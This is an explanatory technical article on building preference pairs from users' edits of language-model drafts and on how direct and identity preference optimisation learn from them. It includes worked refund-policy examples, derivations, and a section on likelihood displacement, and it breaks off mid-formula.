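# Training language models on users' corrections: how preference pairs are made from them and how far the lessons carry over

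## What is a user's correction, and how does it become training data?

A user's correction is an edited version of a language model's output, meant to replace it. People make corrections when they let a model draft something they will have to answer for, such as an email, a medical note or a piece of code. Translators have long corrected machine translations before publishing them, and they call the result a post-edit. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the practice from as early as 1994. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) points out that translation firms typically keep the edited text and discard the machine's version. Anyone who keeps both has a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers can train a model further on such pairs.

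### Probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives a probability to every possible next token. To produce an answer, software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes as the starting point for everything else:

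P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum is the answer's log-probability, which is zero for a text the model is certain to produce and more negative for less likely texts. Suppose a model has written "Refunds take" and gives the token "30" a probability of 0.6 and the token "14" a probability of 0.1. The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −2.30, a difference of 1.79. If all the other tokens are equally probable in both versions, the log-probabilities of the full sentences also differ by 1.79, which means the version with "30" is six times as likely.

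Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each step slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable it makes each possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are target texts, and training raises the log-probability of each token in them. Preference training compares whole responses, so it also uses examples of what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the usual method for training on preference pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers commonly apply after SFT.

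Changing all the weights is expensive, especially for a company that wants a separately tuned model for each customer. An adapter is a small set of added weights that can be trained while the original model stays fixed; LoRA is the best-known kind. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) accept that adapters lower the cost but warn that a model tuned for each user may lose the safety guarantees established by testing the original. Their method keeps the weights fixed. A model infers a description of the user's taste from past edits, and the software adds that description to later prompts.

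### From a log entry to a preference pair

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that drafts replies to customers, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. A customer asks about a refund. The draft gives 30 days, and the employee changes this to 14 and sends the reply. The shop's software stores the customer's question, the draft, and the edited reply. In the resulting preference pair, the question is the prompt, the edited reply is the preferred response, and the draft is the rejected one.

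| Stored triple | Text | Place in the preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How long does a refund take? | Prompt |
| Original | Refunds take 30 days from the day we receive your return. | Rejected response |
| Correction | Refunds take 14 days from the day we receive your return. | Chosen response |

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) write such a triple as (x, y, y′) in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Besides the typed question, x can include the open document, the application's settings or the user's calendar. If the shop includes its refund policy in x, the pair is an example of reading a policy correctly, but without the policy a model can learn little from the pair beyond the number 14.

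Making a pair takes a line of code, but deciding which triples should become pairs is harder. That decision starts with consent, because the customer and the employee wrote to settle a refund, not to train a model. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the code-hosting company GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt. This data may include "outputs accepted or modified by you", which covers corrections. GitHub reports that users accepted suggestions more often after it trained on data from Microsoft employees, but that data mixed many kinds of interaction, so the gain doesn't show how much corrections contributed.

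Misra and colleagues call a draft that nobody changed an empty edit. How common these are depends on the setting. Physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes untouched in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In Berger and colleagues' translation training data, 6.4% of the English–German examples had no edit, compared with 56.7% of the English–Russian ones. An empty edit cannot form a preference pair, because the chosen and rejected responses would be the same text. A model can still be trained to imitate that text, and Berger and colleagues kept their empty edits in the training set partly for that purpose. That seems reasonable when a professional post-editor has left a sentence unchanged, but in the shop's log, an unchanged draft may only mean that the employee was in a hurry.

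A different problem with real edits is knowing why the user made them. The shop may have always paid refunds within 14 days, so the draft was wrong, or the policy may have changed last week. The customer might have a premium account with faster refunds, or the employee might simply feel that 14 sounds friendlier. The log entry looks the same in all four cases, but 14 days is wrong for other customers if the edit reflects a premium account, and wrong for every customer if the employee only chose it to sound friendlier.

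Records of actual editing contain this kind of mixture. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from notes by 73 clinicians. Changes to clinical content were much more common than changes to terminology or style, with 40.0% of the passages involving tests, procedures or orders and 30.3% involving symptoms. Eight coders using a shared codebook agreed only moderately on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The labels also record what changed but not why, so a new detail about a symptom could repair an error or add something the clinician had never said aloud.

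To learn the reasons, the same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Many edits corrected mistakes, such as a misheard drug name or a spouse's medical history assigned to the patient. Others were made to meet billing rules, or for legal protection, as when a clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to". Even a draft that matches the conversation perfectly can need edits like these. Other edits are purely a matter of taste. Baumler and colleagues studied 81 participants who edited drafts of texts like wedding vows and apology letters to make them sound more like themselves. The participants had supplied the facts in advance so that the edits would concern style.

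The last step is to check that the correction is right. Misra and colleagues assume that users' edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. That is plausible for matters of taste, where the user is the authority, but users with a stake in the result can still get facts wrong. The shop's employee, for example, may misremember the policy. Projects that pay for edits usually add a review. For *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark built from edited machine text, 25 expert annotators checked facts, edited and proofread, and two lead editors then validated every submission by hand. The shop can check the 14 against its written policy, but few edits to an email or an essay come with such a document.

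### Picking the better text and writing it

Most preference data comes from annotators rather than users' corrections. An annotator reads two finished responses and picks the better one, often grading how much better it is. Individual judgments are noisy, so projects collect several. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five annotators judged each sample. The dataset keeps the three judgments that agree most closely and drops the sample if even those differ too much. Agreement among annotators does not remove biases they share, and Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the known biases of such data.

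Berger and colleagues distinguish the two methods by the order of events. In an A/B judgment, the annotator compares two existing texts and then states a preference. In post-editing, the editor starts with one text, intends to improve it, and then writes the better version. They call the preferences that come from post-editing reliable "by construction". Reliability is a particular concern in translation, where one version may be more fluent and the other more faithful. Earlier research had also found that annotators agreed less when they compared two translations than when they rated each on a five-point scale. The argument depends on the editor's competence and good faith. If the employee is wrong about the 14 days, the correction produces a clear preference for a false answer.

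A correction also supplies an answer that may be missing from both A and B. Suppose the assistant had drafted two replies, one with 30 days and one with 21. An annotator could reasonably pick 21 as the lesser error, and the right number would still appear nowhere in the data. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, raise this objection to ranking in their work on models that describe images. They add a second one about efficiency, for which they split the difference between a better and a worse response into three parts:

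- the behaviour that people actually want, such as a true statement
- surface features that happen to accompany it, such as the frequent use of certain words
- random variation in phrasing

Two separately generated responses differ in all three respects, so training needs many examples to separate the wanted difference from the rest. When an annotator changes only the wrong segments, nearly all of the difference between the two versions is wanted. The responses in their data averaged 64.4 words after correction, with 2.65 corrected segments each. The refund pair is an extreme case because only one number changed.

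A less obvious difference is who writes the responses. In ordinary preference training, the model or one much like it usually generates both. In a corrected pair, as Misra and colleagues stress, the model generated only the original. The user wrote the chosen response, and if they rewrote the original heavily, the result may be a text the model would almost never produce.

Some developers combine the two procedures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators compared responses from two models and, for some prompts, improved the one they chose. The edited response was then ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Annotators could change the text themselves or tell the model what to fix, so a model wrote some of the edited text. At the Chinese company Baichuan, annotators ranked several responses and rewrote the best one if it fell short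 of the required standard, according to *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024). A person can also mark a bad passage and leave all the rewriting to a model, as in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Other experiments replace the person with a simulated user. Gao and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to edit drafts according to a hidden list of tastes.

The shop's correction takes no extra time, because the employee had to fix the reply anyway. By comparison, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports that workers needed about six minutes per question, whether they marked specific errors or compared whole answers, though they agreed more on the specific errors. In an earlier project, writing an answer from scratch had taken about 15 minutes.

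### Three signals in one edit

Misra and colleagues observe that one edit contains three kinds of feedback which researchers usually study apart.

A model can be trained to imitate the corrected text. In the refund example, SFT would raise the probability of the whole sentence with 14 in it and would not use the original. This signal is weak in one respect, because users often stop editing before the text is as good as it could be. An employee who fixes the number may leave a clumsy phrase in place, and SFT then makes that phrase more probable too. The study by Baumler and colleagues provides some evidence that people stop early. After participants edited their drafts, the texts were still closer in style, by a computer measure, to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided, although the participants felt that the edited texts represented them well.

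The edit also indicates a preference, which is the weaker claim that the correction is better than the original. This can be true even if the correction fixes only some of the original's problems. It doesn't establish how good the correction is, or whether a third version would be better than both.

Finally, the amount of editing indicates how much work the user had to do. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. With words as the units, the refund edit has a distance of 1, or about 0.09 after division by the eleven words of the draft. An assistant that learned the shop's requirements would need less editing over time, and Gao and colleagues aim to minimise the total amount of editing across all interactions. However, the distance is a poor guide to an edit's importance. Replacing a stiff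 greeting with a warm one might have a distance of 5, while correcting the refund period has a distance of only 1, even though the wrong period could lead to a dispute with a customer.

An empty edit carries two of these signals, a text to imitate and a cost of zero, but no preference.

### Five levels of carry-over

A model trained on the refund pair can have learned the correction in several senses. Carry-over is improvement on cases that were not corrected, and we can separate five situations, from the easiest to the most demanding.

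1. The same prompt comes back. Another customer asks, word for word, how long a refund takes, and the model should now answer 14. Memorising one sentence is enough for this, so it is the baseline for carry-over more than an instance of it.
2. A new input needs the same fix. A customer writes, "I sent the shoes back on Monday, when will I see my money?" The wording has changed and the relevant fact has not.
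3. The task is different. The assistant now writes a help page about returns, or answers a question about warranties. The help page needs the 14 days again. The warranty question needs something broader, such as more care with numbers in general.
4. The user is different. A colleague at the same shop wants the same 14 days. Another shop that uses the same model may well have a 30-day policy.
5. Training continues. The shop collects corrections to the retrained model's drafts and trains again, perhaps many times. The 14 days should survive a later round about delivery charges, and should give way if the policy changes.

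A test with a different user can be easy or hard. Misra and colleagues trained models on edits by one simulated user and tested them with another, simulated by a different language model but given the same hidden preferences. They point out that a log of edits may come from one person, in which case training personalises the model, or from many people, in which case it should capture what they have in common. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a pooled log from such a clinic would contain far more changes from some doctors than from others.

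Repeated rounds are already normal practice in large-scale training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six, each with new annotations and responses sampled from the latest models. Each round changes the drafts that people see next, and therefore the mistakes left to correct.

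## How does direct preference optimisation learn from a corrected pair?

Direct preference optimisation uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen while the other is trained. For each preference pair, the software computes the log-probability of both responses under both copies, then calculates how much each response's log-probability has changed since training began. The margin is the chosen response's change minus the rejected response's change, and training adjusts the weights to increase this margin.

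*Direct Preference Optimization* derives its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, from an assumption about how people choose and a penalty on drifting away from a reference model. It might seem simpler to raise the correction's probability and lower the original's, without a reference model. Corrections fit some steps of the paper's derivation badly, so the steps are worth following.

### A model of how people choose

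Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves the chances unchanged.

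Giving each response a single score limits which preferences the model can represent. Suppose people prefer a reply with 14 days to one with 21 in 73% of comparisons, and prefer 21 to 30 equally often. Each preference implies a score difference of 1, so the difference between 14 and 30 must be 2, and the model must predict that people prefer 14 in 88% of comparisons, even if they choose differently. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far a set of preferences departs from this rule and prove that a larger network doesn't remove the resulting error. The problem is hard to detect in a log of corrections, because the check needs three responses and the log usually holds one draft and one correction for each prompt. Such a log also has poor comparison connectivity, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise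 Comparison Data?* (2026) describes as one of two factors that govern how efficiently a model learns from comparisons.

### The best model under a penalty

The next step asks which model would be best if the rewards were known. Choosing the one with the highest average reward is risky. People have judged only responses like those of the reference model, so the reward is unreliable for texts that look very different. A model that pursues reward alone may also end up giving the same few answers. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

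average of r(x, y) − β × average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, and both averages are over responses that π produces. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises π for differing from π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

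This problem has an exact solution:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

We get the best model by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products, makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other model does better, because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_best. The first term is the same for every π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π_best.

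Suppose the correction's reward exceeds the original's by 0.5. With β at 0.1, the best model multiplies the odds of the correction against the original by e⁵, or about 148. With β at 1, it multiplies them by about 1.65. A small β therefore turns small differences in reward into large changes in behaviour.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses and learns from their scores. DPO avoids both by solving the equation for the reward:

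r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. DPO then puts the model in training in the place of π_best, which gives a prediction from quantities that software can compute:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β × margin)

margin = log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)]

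Training should make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

### The refund pair in numbers

In an invented example, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −42 to the corrected refund reply and −40 to the original. After some training, the model being trained assigns −41 to the corrected reply and −44 to the original.

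| Log-probability | Correction (14 days) | Original (30 days) | Correction minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 | −2 |
| After training | −41 | −44 | 3 |
| Change | +1 | −4 | 5 |

Before training, both copies of the model agree, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the margin is 5, which multiplying by β = 0.1 scales to 0.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. The original was about 7 times as likely as the correction before training, and the correction is now about 20 times as likely as the original. This large change in behaviour raises the predicted probability that a person prefers the correction only from 50% to 62%.

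The loss depends on how training has changed the probabilities of the two responses, so it can fall while the wrong answer is still the more likely one. If training had stopped at log-probabilities of −41.5 for the correction and −40.5 for the original, the margin would be 1 and the loss would have improved to 0.644, but the original would still be 2.7 times as likely. Wills and colleagues make the same distinction. They define the accuracy that DPO's loss tracks as how often training has shifted the ratio of the two probabilities towards the preferred response. A high accuracy in this sense doesn't mean that the model's answers have improved. The ratio can shift the right way even when both responses become less likely.

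### What one training step does

The gradient shows how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and each training step moves the weights against it. For one pair, it is:

gradient = −β × σ(−β × margin) × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the quantity after it. A step against the gradient therefore raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. In the refund pair, the shared opening "Refunds take" contributes equally to both terms and cancels, so the step acts on the number and what follows it.

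The factor σ(−β × margin) gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. With β = 0.1, it is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 at a margin of 5. At a margin of 50 it is below 0.01, so the pair has almost no further influence. The leading β scales every step.

*Direct Preference Optimization* also tried the simpler method of raising the preferred response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's without this weight. On summarisation, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training keeps pushing down responses that are already very unlikely.

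### Only the draft came from the model

The loss in direct preference optimisation assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which describes a choice between two finished texts. A user who corrects a draft writes one of the two texts, so that assumption becomes doubtful, although software can still compute the loss.

Misra and colleagues deal with this by describing how users edit. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns the draft y into y′, and they assume a balance equation:

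q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π_best(y′ | x) / π_best(y | x)

The left side compares how readily users change y into y′ with how readily they change y′ into y. On the right side, π_best is the best model under the penalty when the objective is to reduce the expected amount of editing rather than to increase a reward. If π_best makes the 14-day reply 20 times as likely as the 30-day reply, a user must be 20 times as likely to change 30 into 14 as to change 14 into 30.

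The preference follows from asking how two given texts could end up together in the log. Either the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The two routes have these probabilities:

- y is the draft: π_ref(y | x) × q(y′ | x, y)
- y′ is the draft: π_ref(y′ | x) × q(y | x, y′)

The probability that y′ is the correction is the first product divided by the sum of both. The balance equation lets us replace the unknown editing probabilities with π_best, and the result has the Bradley–Terry form:

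P(y′ preferred to y) = σ(log [π_best(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − log [π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

The expression inside σ is the margin that π_best would have, not multiplied by β. DPO multiplies the margin by β, so it recovers π_best exactly only if β is 1. At the usual β of 0.1, the target margin is ten times as large. Misra and colleagues print the formula as σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y′)), where c is the editing cost, but this omits a division by β, so the mismatch is not visible.

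A user who never makes an answer worse cannot satisfy the balance equation. Such a user never changes 14 into 30, so the denominator on the left side is zero. The right side is finite because the penalty leaves some probability on every response the reference model could have written. Misra and colleagues also assume that users have at least a small chance of reaching the best response from any draft. Together with the balance equation, this implies that users sometimes replace the best response with a worse one.

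The example used to show that the assumptions can hold includes such a user. With ten possible responses and a reliability of 0.9, this user turns any draft into the best response with probability 0.91 and into each of the other nine with probability 0.01. When the draft is already the best response, the user replaces it with a worse one 9% of the time. If every change has a cost of 1, the equation holds for a β of about 0.2. A more reliable user requires a smaller β, and a perfect one would require a β of zero, which means no penalty.

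This makes the balance equation more plausible for matters of taste than for facts. One employee changes "Hello" to "Hi" and a colleague changes it back, and the ratio of the two edits partly reflects the shop's style. An employee would only rarely, and by mistake, change a correct refund period to a wrong one, and the frequency of that mistake is a poor measure of how much better the right answer is.

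### Pairs from two fixed sources

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) reaches the Bradley–Terry form without assuming anything about how users edit. A person gives one sentence of feedback, such as a request for shorter emails to a particular boss. The model answers a prompt without the feedback, then revises its answer to follow that feedback. The chosen response always comes from the model acting as a reviser (π⁺), and the rejected response always comes from the original model (π⁻).

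Given two texts, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y came from the reviser and y′ from the original model:

P(y preferred to y′) = π⁺(y | x) π⁻(y′ | x) / [π⁺(y | x) π⁻(y′ | x) + π⁺(y′ | x) π⁻(y | x)]

This is a Bradley–Terry preference with the reward log [π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x)]. A response earns a high reward if the reviser writes it much more often than the original model does. If π⁻ is also the reference model, putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives:

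π_best(y | x) ∝ (π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x)^(1−β))^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When β is 1, the result is π⁺, so DPO would produce the same model as perfect imitation of the reviser. When β is 2, the result is the geometric mean of the two sources. When β is below 1, the trained model exaggerates whatever distinguishes the reviser from the original.

To see how strong the exaggeration is, suppose there are two possible answers. The original model says 14 days 20% of the time and 30 days otherwise, while the reviser says 14 days 90% of the time. The reward ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for 14 days and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for 30 days, so 14 days is 36 times better by this measure. The best model multiplies the original odds of 14 days, 0.25, by 36^(1/β). The table also includes a matter of taste, opening with "Hello", which the original model does 40% of the time and the reviser 60%.

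| β | Best model says 14 days | Best model opens with "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 77% |
| 0.1 | all but about 1 in 900 trillion | 99.95% |

The shop wants near certainty about the refund period. For the greeting, however, the optimum turns a slight preference into a rule, even though the reviser opened differently 40% of the time. Stephan and colleagues chose a β of 0.1 for their training. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, but the table shows the direction in which it pushes the model.

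The formula assumes that the two sources write independently of each other, so some pairs come out reversed. In the refund case, the usual pair has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the reversed pair, in which the reviser writes 30 and the original model writes 14, has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. These occasional reversals keep the optimum finite. An employee who reads the draft doesn't produce reversed pairs, because they leave a draft that already gives 14 unchanged. The reviser in Stephan and colleagues' method also reads the original answer, so the formula only approximates their own data. They confirmed the formula in a simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, but they drew the two sides independently, so the simulation tests the algebra and not the assumption.

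### A preference without exceptions

If reversed pairs never occur, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Wills and colleagues restate a standard result about this kind of loss, which is that the scaled margin with the lowest expected loss is log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the chosen response wins a comparison. That is 1 for a response that wins 73% of the time, 4.6 for one that wins 99% of the time, and infinite for one that always wins. In the refund example, a margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.474, a margin of 50 gives 0.0067, and a margin of 100 gives 0.00005.

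*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that when one response always wins, the penalty meant to keep the model close to the reference has no influence on the optimum. The winning response's lead in reward must be infinite, so the best model gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large β is.

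They add that the problem is worse with little data. If people prefer a response 80% of the time and three of them judge it, all three will choose it in about half of cases, and the data will then show a unanimous preference. A correction log is a more extreme case, because each draft normally has only one correction. Even if two out of ten employees would have left the draft alone, the log shows only the one who changed it.

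Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three abstract answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a dataset in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*, once each. They trained for 18,000 steps and ran each setting ten times. DPO always moved towards putting all of the probability on *a*, however strong the penalty was. They also report that if an answer never wins a comparison, DPO pushes its probability towards zero. In a correction log, nearly every draft that a user changed is such an answer, since it appears only as the rejected response.

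They suggest that the older procedure with a separate reward model is less affected by this. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, holding its scores down during training, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Real DPO runs don't reach an infinite margin either, because the weight in the gradient shrinks as the margin grows and developers stop after a limited number of steps. The final margin therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β. Contradictory corrections can also limit the margin. If nine employees make an edit and a tenth makes the opposite one for nearly the same prompt, the scaled margin that minimises the loss is log 9, or about 2.2. At a β of 0.1, the margin itself is still about 22, more than four times the one in the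 refund example.

### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a target. They trace the runaway margin to the logarithm in log [p / (1 − p)]. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to this quantity, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO instead rewards the chance of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise explains that DPO's implied reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the penalty, whereas the preferences in IPO are bounded.

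For a recorded pair, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor:

(margin − 1/(2β))²

The 2 appears because each pair enters the calculation twice, once in the recorded order with a target of 1/β and once in the reverse order with a target of 0. The value that best fits both targets is halfway between them, at 1/(2β).

With β at 0.1, the target is 5, the margin reached in the refund example. The IPO loss has fallen from 25 to 0, so the pair no longer changes the weights. If other pairs pushed its margin up to 8, the loss would rise to 9 and training would bring the margin back towards 5. The same increase would lower the DPO loss.

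This gives β its intended role again. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and people always prefer the first. IPO's best model gives the first answer a probability of 99.3% when β is 0.1, 62% when it is 1, and 51% when it is 10. DPO's best model gives it 100% in all three cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four answers and left language models to future work.

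A fixed target has two drawbacks for corrections. It is the same whether the user fixed a wrong refund period or a misplaced comma. It also measures change from the reference model, so reaching it may not make the correction more likely than the draft. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model is higher by more than the target, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. This can easily happen with heavily rewritten drafts. If the reference model gave a rewritten email a log-probability of −120 and its own draft −40, reaching a target of 5 would leave the draft ahead by 75.

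The proof that IPO's simple squared loss matches its original objective also assumes that both responses are independent samples from the same source. A draft and its correction violate this assumption. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's optimum depends on how the pairs are sampled as well as on the reference model. IPO's target still stops the margin from growing without limit, but the proof no longer guarantees that the resulting model is the best one under the penalty.

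IPO's target applies only to the difference between the two changes in log-probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but doesn't keep either probability near its old value. In the refund example, log-probabilities of −52 for the correction and −55 for the original would also give a margin of 5 and a loss of zero, although the correction would then be about 22,000 times less likely than before training.

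## Why can pairs that differ by a few words damage a model?

When a correction changes a single word, the chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical, and training can lower the loss by widening the margin between their log-probabilities while making both less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that no user has checked. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

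### The shared opening cancels

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin as a sum over tokens. Each token of the chosen response adds its change in log-probability since training began, and each token of the rejected response subtracts its own.

A token's probability depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. Up to the first changed word, both responses therefore have exactly the same changes, and these cancel whatever the model's weights are. Here is the refund pair under the reference model, with invented figures:

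| Part of the reply | Correction | Original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refunds take" | −6.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| "14" or "30" | −2.3 | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| "days from the day we receive your return." | −33.7 | −33.5 | −0.2 |
| Whole reply | −42 | −40 | −2 |

The probability of the opening, "Refunds take", can still change during training, because a step that adjusts the number changes weights that also produce the opening. The loss would stay the same even if the opening became ten times less likely.

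When the preferred answer is "Refunds take 14 days" and the rejected one is "Refunds take 30 days", the identical endings don't cancel out because they follow different numbers. Training raises the probability of "days" after "Refunds take 14" and lowers it after "Refunds take 30". The model's internal state is nearly the same in both cases, so the two pushes interfere with each other, and neither has anything to do with the refund policy. Both are weak while the model is almost certain of "days". The downward push grows as "days" becomes less likely, because a token's log-probability changes more for a given change in its score when its probability is lower.

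### The loss falls while the right answer fades

In the earlier example, training moved the correction from −42 to −41 and the original from −40 to −44. Suppose a different run moves the correction to −46 and the original to −52.

| | Correction | Original | Margin | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First run | −41 | −44 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Second run | −46 | −52 | 8 | 0.371 |

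The second run has the lower loss, but it has made the right answer about 55 times less likely than before training. The margin is large only because the original answer has become about 160,000 times less likely. Developers who track only the loss and the margin will miss the fall in the right answer's probability, so they also need to plot the log-probability of the corrections.

Probabilities add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Suppose that after "Refunds take" the model first gave "30" a probability of 60%, "14" 10%, and all other tokens together 30%. If training cuts "30" to 0.1% and "14" to 2%, then "14" has gone from one-sixth as likely as "30" to 20 times as likely. The remaining 97.9% belongs to continuations such as "21", "about" or "two", and the pair contains no information about which of them are acceptable. Razin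 and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as "two weeks" would be here, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced both kinds in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

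| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" with a space before it |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

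When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred token went to other spellings of the right answer. When they had similar meanings, much of it often went to the opposite answer. Earlier work attributed such falls to long responses, large datasets or models with too little capacity, but none of these can be necessary if training on one prompt with one-token responses is enough to cause them. The falls were similar in models without the initial SFT and in models trained with IPO, whose target limits only the margin between the two responses.

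### Why similar responses fall together

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) showed in controlled settings that pairs differing by only a few tokens can cause the effect. Razin and colleagues looked instead at how the model represents the two responses.

For any text so far, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. It also has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results (a dot product) gives the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose these lists had only two coordinates, the first of which stood for agreement:

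- "No" is (−2, 1)
- "Never" is (−3, 1)
- "Yes" is (2, 1)

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their vectors, (1, 0), which points towards agreement. This step changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. "No" therefore gains 1 on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No". Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors in a way that helps "No", so the result depends on which effect is larger. In the refund pair, the main difference between "14" and "30" might be that 14 is smaller, in which case "7" or "3" could gain most.

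For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

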